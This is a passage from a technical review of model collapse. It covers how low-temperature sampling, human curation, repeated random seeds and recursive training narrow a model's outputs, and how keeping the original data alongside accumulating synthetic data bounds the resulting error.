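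The training method, like the sampler, can narrow a model's outputs. Mayer, Luzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* that maximum-likelihood fitting often gives biased estimates, which concentrate a model on outputs that are already likely. In the bell-curve case, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is on average $1 - 1/M$ times the true variance, where $M$ is the number of samples. For a given $M$, this factor is the same in every generation, and it is close to 1 when $M$ is large.

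### Always choosing the likeliest answer

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most likely output. Models that label data often work this way. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in healthcare that contain no clue as to who is a doctor and who is a nurse. Suppose people labelled two thirds of the women as nurses. A model would then make the fewest errors by answering "nurse" every time. If users post its labels online and the next model learns from them, the share of women labelled as nurses rises.

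A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the proportion steady, but it is right on only five ninths of the pictures. Always answering "nurse" would be right on two thirds of them, so the best guess for each picture distorts the dataset.

From this Taori and Hashimoto derive a condition for stability. In every round people add $m$ newly labelled examples, and the current model labels another $k$. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a model's labels are expected to be more skewed than its training data, whatever mix of labels it learned from. If $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does, the skew of the model's labels never departs from that of the human labels by more than

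$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The skew is bounded because the feedback loop has a gain below one. Each round's model adds at most $\delta$ to the skew it inherits, and only a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the new data passes that skew on. If models label 80 per cent of the new examples, the worst case is $\delta(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots) = 5\delta$, so a skew of one percentage point can grow to at most five. Without new human labels, the gain is one and this bound no longer holds.

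Their experiments show that the drift depends heavily on $\delta$. In one, half the images were dogs and the classifier reproduced that proportion well. The dog share rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, with the model supplying 80 per cent of the labels. Accuracy improved during those rounds because the dataset was growing, so a developer who watched accuracy alone would have missed the drift.

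The second experiment used pictures of activities in which 60 to 80 per cent of the people were labelled "female". The average share labelled female was 70 per cent in the data, 90 per cent in the first model's predictions and 97 per cent after 16 rounds with 80 per cent model labels. Most of the increase, 20 of the 27 points, appeared before any feedback took place. On the log-odds scale, the 16 rounds together added slightly less than the first model alone. Activities with mostly male labels became more male in the same way.

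Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2, a small language model. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens and draws at random from the rest. Beam search keeps several candidate texts in progress and looks for the most probable complete text. The researchers counted quotation marks, which were common in repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theoretical bound. Taori and Hashimoto say this happened because beam search isn't guaranteed to reproduce the proportions in the model's training data.

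They also suppressed the effect by training a model until it had nearly memorised its data. With beam search, its output was about as stable as the sampling model's and ended at 0.8 quotation marks per text. But the model became much worse at predicting unseen text, with perplexity rising from 32 to 599.

### Repeated selection of favourites

People choose among outputs too. The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users typically enlarge only the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each model trains on such favourites.

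In their model, a chooser sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is a score for its appeal. If $K$ is very large, a round of selection multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Each round therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds between two outputs, the difference between their scores, whereas temperature multiplies the log-odds.

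Selection can still look explosive. If one output is twice as attractive as the rest and starts with a share of 1 per cent, its share grows to about 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39 and 56 per cent over seven rounds. The share nearly doubles each round while the output is rare, so the gain measured this way is close to 2, but growth slows once the output is common. The preference driving this growth comes from outside the loop and does not strengthen as variety disappears.

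The losses accelerate when people choose from few candidates and all firmly prefer the same style. Suppose everyone picks an image in that style whenever at least one of four has it. Another style is then picked only if all four images lack the preferred one, so the share of the other styles falls from 90 per cent to $0.9^4$, or 66 per cent, then to 19 and 0.1 per cent. They lose 27, 72 and 99 per cent of their remaining share in successive rounds. Real users disagree with one another, which weakens the effect.

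Ferbach and colleagues prove that training only on selected outputs eventually leaves just those with the highest score, in their original relative proportions. Many different outputs can survive if people like them equally. The average score rises fastest when scores differ most, and stops rising when they are all equal. For large $K$, $t$ rounds of this process give the same model as one round of preference training with a weight of $1/t$ on the penalty for departing from the original model.

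They tested this on small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the score was the probability that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. In another run the score was a classifier's confidence, regardless of class. The classes still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others, so selection can narrow the output even when it doesn't deliberately favour any class. Mixing two real images with every selected one kept the classes roughly equal while the average score still improved. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough when some choosers deliberately picked against the general preference.

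Unlike sampling at a low temperature, selection can preserve a rare output if people prefer it. Selecting for correctness raises separate questions because the judge no longer goes by taste.

### A random seed used twice

A loop can also amplify at a temperature of 1 if the model uses the same random draws for many texts. Programs generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a developer sets one seed for a batch of prompts, vLLM uses the same random draws for each prompt. A word favored by the fourth random draw then appears fourth in many unrelated texts.

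Fine-tuning on these texts makes the word more likely. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same random draw favors the word again, and because its probability is now higher, it appears in more texts. In one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, and a single phrase ended up in nearly all the samples.

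Liu and Han then tested the effects of sharing and repeating seeds separately. When all prompts shared a seed that changed every generation, the fraction stayed at 0.95. When each prompt had its own seed and kept it, the fraction stayed above 0.99. The collapse occurred only when the seed was both shared and repeated, so changing how seeds are assigned can prevent it without human data. With separate seeds, the third-generation model regained most of its variety, but 46 per cent of its texts still opened with the favoured phrase.

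The collapse did not occur at a temperature of 0.7, presumably because random draws matter less when sampling favors the model's most probable tokens more strongly. Without the repeated seed, three of eight models became incoherent within three generations while their diversity scores stayed high. Liu and Han found signs of a shared seed in the data from a published model-collapse experiment, so faulty sampling may explain some of the fastest collapses in the literature.

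### Two possible endings in an agent's notes

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, shows that a self-reinforcing loop can move in either direction from the same start. Language models answered a question from a store of notes and added each answer to the store, which began with ten notes, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the model saw eight notes picked at random, and no notes were deleted from the store.

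The models never changed, so this is not retraining, and Chen and colleagues say they do not claim that their results carry over to it. Training on a whole dataset averages out much of the luck involved in reading eight notes.

Of the first 15 runs, eight ended with 7 to 31 per cent false notes and seven with 51 to 99 per cent, with none in between. In a larger set of 220 runs, 39 ended low, 173 ended high and eight (3.6 per cent) fell in the gap. The runs split this way because models repeated the falsehood more often when they saw more false notes. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a simulated reader that ignored the notes and erred at a fixed rate of 30 per cent, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle, with 35 to 50 per cent false notes.

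Few of the real runs had a false share close to the average. Averaging over repeated runs of an amplifying loop can mislead, because the mean can fall where almost no single run ends. In some runs, positive feedback also favored correct notes, which reproduced themselves too once enough had accumulated.

### Which practices create these conditions

Some methods that remove unlikely outputs do not make later losses larger. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes top-$k$ sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. With a perfect learner, the first round deletes all the other tokens and later rounds delete nothing, so the damage persists without growing. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 90 per cent would remove about a tenth of the remaining tokens each round, cutting 100 equally likely tokens to 90, then 81, then 73, and eventually stopping at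 nine.

The more dangerous methods are low temperature, beam search, strong truncation or guidance in image generators, and best-of-many selection by judges with similar tastes. They are common because they improve the single answer or picture that a user sees. They form a loop only when the results enter another model's training data. Developers who generate their own training data can use a temperature of 1 for it and a lower one in their products. They have no such control over text and images from the web, where other people chose the settings and decided which results to publish. Taori and Hashimoto note that Google researchers worried about this early on and began to mark their translation system's output so that they could keep it out of the system's own training data.

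## How degradation grows in recursive training experiments

In nearly every recursive training experiment, models get worse. The decline is consistent with a vicious circle, meaning a gain above one, only if it accelerates over the generations.

In a short run, an accelerating decline is hard to distinguish from a steady or slowing one. Suppose each round multiplies the inherited damage by 0.8, 1 or 1.2, then adds one unit of new damage. After three rounds, the totals are 2.4, 3 and 3.6 units, and ordinary noise could easily hide the differences. After ten rounds, they are 4.5, 10 and 26. Most of the experiments below ran for three to 15 generations.

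The scale used to measure degradation can also make it appear to speed up or slow down. Perplexity is the exponential of the test loss, so if the loss rises by a steady 0.1 per round, perplexity goes from 20 to 22.1, 24.4 and 27.0, which looks like mild acceleration. Test scores with a floor make degradation appear to slow down, because a model that solves 5 per cent of the problems cannot lose another ten points.

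### The Nature experiment

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known language experiment in Nature in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations, which together were the same size as the original dataset. They ran the whole experiment five times.

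When later generations trained without any original data, perplexity on human text rose from about 20 to 28. OPT-125m had scored 115 before fine-tuning, so the recursive models lost about a fifth of the improvement in test loss that fine-tuning had produced. The paper also gives 34 as the average perplexity after fine-tuning on human text, and does not explain the difference from 20. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, the researchers saw only minor degradation. However, those models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison changed both the data and the length of training.

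Every generation continued blocks of the original human text, so the loop was not fully closed. These prompts helped keep the output on the subjects of the original articles, but it could still drift off topic. In the paper's example, the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The models in the Nature experiment generated text with a five-way beam search, a biased sampler that had already made text more repetitive with each round in Taori and Hashimoto's tests. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of finite sampling from that of favouring likely text. To test whether repetition was to blame, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. But the penalty introduces its own bias by forcing the model into less likely wording. Drayson,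 Yilmaz and Lampos later studied the sampling method itself in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*.

*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) read the perplexity values for ten generations off the published graphs. By its measure, the jump at the onset of collapse was 3.8 times as large without original data as with 10 per cent of it. The paper treats the curves as consistent with self-amplification. One of its indicators divides the current gap by the largest gap so far, and this ratio jumps at the onset and stays high. That is evidence that the damage lasted, but damage can last without amplifying itself if each round passes on the existing error in full (a gain of one) or adds a fresh error. With 10 per cent of the original data, the five runs drew closer together again. The paper interprets this as settling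 into a stable collapsed state, which would mean that the degradation was not accelerating.

### Restarting the model or carrying its weights forward

A degraded model can affect its successor through its output, if the successor trains on it, and through its weights (parameters), if the successor starts from them. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, separated these two effects. They also used OPT-125m, with 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from software documentation, for 50 generations. Each model wrote one continuation per passage, and the next model trained only on those continuations. In one arm, every generation started from the original OPT-125m, while in the other, each started from the previous model's weights.

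They sampled at a temperature of 1 with a nucleus threshold of 95 per cent, which is a much weaker bias than beam search. To measure variety, they gave every model the same prompts, turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and calculated

$$\log |G| = \sum_{j=1}^{384} \log \lambda_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the spread of the answers along direction $j$. The sum falls when answers become alike. The table gives its change from the original model.

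| Generation | Restarted each time | Weights carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 3 | −89 | −68 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 8 | −159 | −483 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

A change of −151 leaves each of the 384 directions with about two thirds of its original spread on average, and a change of −1,537 leaves about 2 per cent.

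Nearly all of the contraction in the restarted arm happened in the first eight generations, although Gu and colleagues describe it as gradual. The average change was −145 over generations 9 to 29 and −151 over generations 30 to 50. The other arm went far lower, so the restarted models still had variety to lose. Feedback through data alone seems to have had a gain below one here, probably because the original OPT-125m learned from human text and every restart brings back some of that text's influence.

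The two arms looked much the same for six generations. Then the loss per round in the arm that carried weights forward rose from 29 to 121, and to 206 in the round after that. This is the clearest acceleration in any of these experiments, and a five-generation study would have missed it. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model put more probability on its top choices, so the same sampling settings produced less varied text. That would be a vicious circle, because training on narrower output would make the next output narrower still.

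The acceleration did not last. Losses shrank again after generation 8, and more than half of the decline had reversed by generation 16. Between generations 34 and 35 the measure jumped from −1,323 to −305, then fell back to −1,285 one generation later. No human data entered training at those points, so this narrowing was not an absorbing state. Each arm has only one series, so it is unclear how typical these swings are.

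Carrying weights forward also means more training. By generation 50, the model that kept its weights had made 250 passes over small synthetic datasets, while each restarted model had made five. A third arm that carried weights forward while training on human text would show how much narrowing comes from prolonged training alone. Repeated random seeds are a less likely cause, because Gu and colleagues gave each passage its own seed, and doing so kept diversity high in Liu and Han's tests.

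### Code models lose most at the start

Quality can be measured more directly in code, because tests can check whether a program works. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round a model wrote solutions to a fixed set of prompts, and the next model trained on 5,000 of those solutions for 3,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved in one attempt on HumanEval+, a standard programming test, when nobody filtered the programs used for training.

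| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 | 26.2 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 | 18.3 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 12.2 | 13.4 |

For every model except Qwen2.5-Coder, the first round caused between 64 and 81 per cent of the total loss. On a second test, MBPP+, the first round caused the largest loss for all four models. The damage was severe but mostly did not accelerate. Qwen2.5-Coder, however, lost two thirds of its remaining score in the last round. That could be the start of a steeper fall or just chance, and five rounds are too few to tell.

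A large first drop may have little to do with recursion. Training for three thousand steps on a narrow set of programs could harm a model even if people had written the programs, and the study has no matching run on human-written code.

Song and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of growing concentration. In their model, $\Sigma_t$ describes how a model's programs vary in round $t$, and each round transforms it by the same matrix $A$:

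$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^\top$$

If $A$ stays the same from round to round and stretches one direction more than the rest, that direction's share of the variation grows every round. This growth would be a vicious circle, but both conditions are assumptions, and the test scores do not establish that retraining works this way.

Filtering changed how far the models' scores fell, but all still ended below where they started. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a check that programs compile raised the share of training programs that ran from 33 to 90 per cent, though a program that runs can still give the wrong answer. The final model kept 23 per cent of its original score on the basic HumanEval test, compared with 11 per cent without a filter. When the model rated its own programs, it kept 32 per cent of its HumanEval score but did no better than the unfiltered model on MBPP. In another single comparison,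 adding 5 per cent fresh, verified code to a filtered loop did not help either.

### Larger models and a human-text control

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. It used continual pretraining, which resumes a model's original kind of training on new text. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and was then trained on them, keeping its weights from one round to the next.

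The declines were small. When the models wrote without a prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version's average over six tests fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and 58.6 over three rounds, and the larger version's fell from 65.3 to 64.5, 64.2 and 63.6. The smaller model's perplexity on human text rose from 11.0 to 11.3, 11.7 and 11.8. The degradation shows no sign of accelerating, but three rounds are too few to rule out a slight acceleration.

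This study did include a human-text control. Training on a billion tokens from a curated collection raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so the decline was due to the synthetic text and not simply to the extra training.

Nakamura and colleagues also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare synthetic and human texts as training material. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the synthetic text in 11 per cent of cases in the first round, 6 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third. When each text began with 64 tokens of human writing, the figures were 19, 16 and 13 per cent. Human prompts evidently slow the decline in text quality. This matters for interpreting the Nature and *SIGMA* results, because both used prompts of that length.

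In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues attribute the mixed evidence partly to inconsistent tools and measures. They are building collapsebench, a framework that automates the cycle of choosing data, training and generating, so that researchers can change one condition at a time. In their continual-pretraining runs, accuracy fell consistently when a high share of the data was synthetic, and realistic data selection partly offset the decline. A consistent fall alone doesn't show whether the decline was speeding up, steady or slowing down.

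### When facts fail before fluency

A model can keep writing well while it gets more facts wrong. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) followed Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, for about 15 generations. The researchers started with 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens and replaced 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the training text with the model's own continuations. After each generation, they asked the model 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions.

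One question was about what had motivated the Spanish in the Americas. With 25 per cent synthetic text, the model at first chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with 99.9 per cent probability. By generation 6 it chose "escaping oppression at home" with 94 per cent probability, rising to 98 per cent by generation 10. Fluency outlasted factual accuracy mainly when the training mix still contained human text. With only synthetic text, both failed early, and the model was producing broken phrases by generation 4.

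Keisha and colleagues fitted a straight line to the decline and found that accuracy fell by 0.84 percentage points per generation. Training on passages about religion and testing on questions about religion reduced the loss to 0.05 points. The line gives the average rate of decline but doesn't show whether the decline was steady. Their more detailed results also need caution, because in a comparison of question formats the appendix reports an average accuracy of 72 per cent for short-answer questions, while the scale of the corresponding graph stops at 35 per cent.

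Image generators also lose different qualities at different speeds, as when biased sampling kept Alemohammad and colleagues' handwritten digits legible while their variety disappeared.

### What averages and diversity scores miss

In the Nature experiment, perplexity on human text rose from 20 to 28. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, this rise could mean that every token became 1.4 times less likely, or that one token in twenty became about 800 times less likely while the rest did not change. In the second case, the model would have almost lost the ability to predict part of the language.

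Shumailov and colleagues plotted histograms of the first model's scores for text written by later models. Later generations wrote more text that was very likely under the first model, but they also produced a longer tail of text that the first model would almost never have written. The models were losing variety and adding errors at the same time, which push the average score in opposite directions, so the average would partly hide the change. In Keisha and colleagues' all-synthetic runs, the perplexity of the model's own text stayed stable between generations 5 and 10 while its perplexity on human text rose, so a developer who checked only the first figure would have seen no problem.

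Diversity can be lexical (words and phrases), syntactic (sentence structures) or semantic (meanings). A model could express one idea in many words, or put many ideas into the same sentence pattern. Gu and colleagues tracked both wording and meaning. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 73 to 33 per cent in the restarted arm and from 72 to 25 per cent in the arm that carried weights forward. The arms differed more in repetition. The chance that two randomly chosen phrases matched rose from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 75 with restarts and 1 in 10 without them. Neither measure isolates sentence structure.

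The loss of variety also depends on the task. By the end of the restarted arm, variety had fallen by 232 for creative writing prompts and by 51 to 81 for the other kinds. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different numbers of prompts, but a general average would understate the loss in creative writing.

More diversity does not always mean better performance, either. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relation between test scores and the average difference in meaning among synthetic texts. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) suggests that collapse happens when a model trains on text it could already have predicted. If so, even a varied dataset can be poor training material.

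Rare outputs disappear fastest in the first rounds of training, so degradation may level off either because the loop has corrected itself or because few rare outputs are left to lose. Telling these apart requires scoring rare material separately.

### From small experiments to large systems

These experiments show that careless recursive training can damage real language models within a few rounds. They are a poor basis for predicting how fast a leading company's models would degrade, because the company's training differs from the experiments in some ways that could speed up degradation and others that could slow it.

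Small models have less room for rare knowledge, which probably makes them more prone to degrade. The milder declines in OLMo 2 fit that idea, but those models also trained on different data, with different methods and for only three rounds. In the code study, the 7-billion-parameter model kept the largest share of its score, but the smallest model did not keep the smallest share, so size alone does not explain the results.

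Fine-tuning experiments can underestimate the danger of collapse because the starting model retains what it learned from human text, or overestimate it because intensive training on a tiny dataset may damage abilities that broader training would preserve. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that larger models trained from scratch would show the same collapse, but they did not run that experiment because of the energy it would require.

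Most of these loops also use raw or lightly filtered output and discard earlier data. Schaeffer and colleagues consider discarding the data unrealistic. *Collapse or Thrive* found that replacing all human data caused collapse in every setting it studied. When synthetic data accumulated beside human data but each model could train only on a fixed-size sample, test loss rose slowly instead of exploding.

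Researchers could measure the gain more directly than by waiting for the degradation curve to bend. They could put two models that differ only in how degraded they already are through the same round of training, repeat the run several times, and check whether the gap between them widens. If it does, the gain is above one for that measure, even if the experiment lasts only one generation.

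## Keeping the original data while synthetic data accumulates

Most of those experiments discarded each dataset once the newest model had generated another, and that choice causes much of the damage. Each later model trains only on the previous model's output, so sampling errors in that output affect it fully. The twentieth model is connected to the human data only through the 19 models before it. If developers keep all the data, the twentieth model trains on 20 datasets, and the errors in any one of them have much less effect.

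*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* introduced this argument in 2024. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same training loops with and without discarding old data, using models that generate text, molecules and faces.

### Stories, molecules and faces

The language models had 9 to 125 million parameters and were first trained on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated these stories, so the original data were also synthetic, but they can stand in for human data because they didn't come from the models being trained. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size. A new model was then trained from scratch, for one pass, on either that collection alone or all the data so far, including the original stories.

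The table gives the test loss of the smallest model.

| Sampling temperature | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

By the fourth round, the three larger models had lost 0.53 to 0.66 under replacement and gained 0.12 to 0.14 under accumulation. Accumulation also kept the loss stable at the lower temperature, but biased sampling can still slowly shift the proportions of different outputs in a growing dataset.

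Under accumulation, the fourth model trains on four times as much text as the first, which alone could explain why it does better than under replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a control with equally large datasets that came entirely from the latest model. In this control, the fourth model's loss was 2.18 at a temperature of 1. Dataset size therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation, and keeping the older data accounts for the rest.

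The loss probably fell from 1.82 to 1.74 because of longer training, not because the synthetic stories helped. In a run with a fifth of the original stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth round, but three passes over the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99.

The molecule experiment used diffusion models that generate the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, starting from 40,000 examples. Over eight rounds, the test loss stayed roughly constant when synthetic data was added to the earlier data. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss rose sharply in the first synthetic round and changed little afterwards.

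Accumulation worked less well in an experiment on faces, which used autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. It can also generate a new face from random numbers. Under replacement, the generated faces eventually all looked alike. Under accumulation, the test error still rose from round to round, though much more slowly. The generated faces kept their main differences, such as gender, but lost glasses and accessories.

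The same autoencoder could still rebuild photographs of people with glasses and hats. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that it retained these details but that a smaller region of its possible inputs produced them, so random inputs rarely did. A model can therefore stop generating a rare feature long before it loses the ability to represent it.

### Why the error stays bounded

Linear regression shows why the two arrangements differ. Let $E_1$ be the first model's expected test error. Under replacement, each generation adds the same error, so the total is $nE_1$ after $n$ generations.

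Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up $1/n$ of the data. The older data on their own give the previous estimate, $\hat w_{n-1}$. The new batch on its own would give $\hat w_{n-1} + \varepsilon_n$, where $\varepsilon_n$ is its random error. The new estimate is the weighted average of the two:

$$\hat w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(\hat w_{n-1} + \varepsilon_n) = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_n}{n}$$

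Squaring the error turns $1/n$ into $1/n^2$, and independent squared errors add up:

$$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

The purely synthetic control falls between the two. It replaces the data each generation with a batch whose size grows linearly, so the total is $E_1(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n)$, which grows without limit but only logarithmically in $n$.

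The next table starts from an error of 0.1.

| Generation | Replacement | Growing, purely synthetic data | Accumulation | Human share under accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.146 | 20% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.160 | 5% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 1% |

In this calculation, inherited errors persist in full even though the original data stay in the dataset. The model already sits at the average of everything in the dataset, and its next batch is centred on that same average, so the old data do not pull it back towards the truth. The previous estimate enters the new one with a coefficient, or gain, of one, just as it does under replacement. The total error is bounded only because each new error is smaller than the one before.

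Later work extended the bound beyond regression. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, found the same limit of $\pi^2/6$ for estimating the average of almost any distribution. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, allowed batches of any size and proved that, for a bell curve with no new human data, the expected squared error in the estimated centre always stays between one and two times its starting value.

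The factor of two comes from adding up the error that each new item contributes. When the dataset reaches $k$ items, the newest item shifts the average by $1/k$ of its own random error, which adds about $1/k^2$ to the squared error, in units of the variance. If the dataset began with $N$ human items, these additions sum to less than $1/N$, the squared error of the human sample. Adding items one at a time nearly doubles the squared error. Equal batches multiply it by 1.64, and batches that triple the dataset each time multiply it by only about 1.33.

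Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When they added only generated images, the quality score never got better than its starting value, but it stayed bounded.

These results mostly concern averages over many imagined runs, which can mislead, as they did for the width of the bell curve under replacement. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved results for almost every individual run of regression and bell-curve fitting. In both cases, models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the data.

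### An urn with 100 human items

A Pólya urn gives an intuition for accumulation. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any of these studies. The urn starts with 100 human-made items, 60 red and 40 blue. A perfect model learns the current shares and generates one item at a temperature of 1. That item goes into the urn, nothing is taken out, and the model learns the new shares before generating the next item.

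The share of red items eventually settles down, but its final value is random. Across many repetitions it averages 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{101}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

About 95 per cent of runs end between 50 and 69 per cent red. Half of the eventual variance arises during the first 100 additions, because later ones barely change the proportions of such a large collection. When each new batch of 100 replaces the previous data instead, one colour always takes over eventually.

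An early chance shift in the red share persists on average, but does not grow. If the first hundred additions happen to raise the share to 65 per cent, its expected value stays at 65 per cent from then on.

Keeping the original data removes the absorbing state, but the tails can still become thinner. If one of the 100 original items is green, green has a 99 per cent chance of vanishing under replacement. In the urn it cannot vanish, because the original item is still there. But its share ends below 0.7 per cent in half of all runs, and below 0.5 per cent in 39 per cent of them. The average stays at 1 per cent because gains are less frequent than losses but larger.

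### When each model can train on only part of the data

Accumulating data requires more computation with each generation, since the hundredth model has to process 100 times as much data as the first. *Collapse or Thrive*, from the same research group, examined a way to limit that computation, in which developers keep all the data but train each model on a random sample of fixed size.

The group compared the arrangements in five settings: fitting bell curves, regression, density estimation, fine-tuning, and training small language models on TinyStories. Models trained with a fixed sample size did worse than under full accumulation but better than under replacement. Their test loss usually levelled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation.

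Estimating the centre of a bell curve shows why the plateau is higher. The full dataset still stabilises, because each new batch is a smaller share of it. But each model also picks up the sampling error of its own training set and passes some of it back to the dataset through its output. If every batch and training set is as large as the original data, the expected squared error levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's. By the hundredth round, only about 1 per cent of a typical training set is original data.

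The group also retested, under full accumulation, three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. In one, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples per round. Over ten rounds, test loss worsened under replacement but not under accumulation. These models are much larger than the TinyStories models, but ten rounds of fine-tuning are still far from repeated training on the whole web.

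*Collapse or Thrive* gives exact limits for a single bell curve under accumulation. The expected variance ends at 98.4 per cent of its original value with 100 samples per round, and at 84 per cent with ten.

### Errors that all point the same way

The bounds so far assume that errors are random and partly cancel. Systematic errors, which push every model in the same direction, shrink more slowly under accumulation.

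Density estimation provides a clear case. The method places a small bump over every data point and adds the bumps together. To generate a new point, the program picks an old one at random and shifts it by a small random amount. If the bumps have a fixed width $h$, every synthetic batch is therefore a little more spread out than the data behind it. Under replacement, the variance grows by $h^2$ in every round. Under accumulation, it grows by

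$$h^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{t}\right)$$

after $t$ rounds, because the extra spread always has the same sign and shrinks like $1/t$ and not $1/t^2$. This sum has no upper limit, so the test loss eventually diverges even though all the original data are still there.

The divergence is extremely slow. If the data have a variance of 1 and $h$ is 0.1, 100 rounds of replacement double the variance, while 100 rounds of accumulation raise it by about 5 per cent. Doubling it under accumulation would take more than $10^{43}$ rounds. *Collapse or Thrive* also proves that the variance stays bounded if the bumps get narrower as the dataset grows, which is how statisticians normally choose their width. In some of the experiments, synthetic points even lowered the test loss by filling gaps between the original ones.

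A systematic error might also explain the autoencoders' slow decline, since autoencoders tend to smooth away fine detail. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the cause open. They also mention an earlier image study by Martínez and colleagues in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation. This seemed to happen only when each round added twice as many synthetic images as the dataset already held. Random error alone would not explain the rapid decline, because the bound on that error is especially low when the dataset triples every round. But two thirds of the data would always come from the newest model, so a flawed generator would explain it.

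### When one stray output spoils the fit

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied accumulation for maximum-likelihood fitting in general. They proved that every model stays close to the truth, even as the human share of the data approaches zero, if the batches are large enough and the model family is smooth. Smoothness means roughly that a small change in the parameters changes the probabilities only slightly. The required batch size grows slowly with the number of rounds, and going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies it by less than 16.

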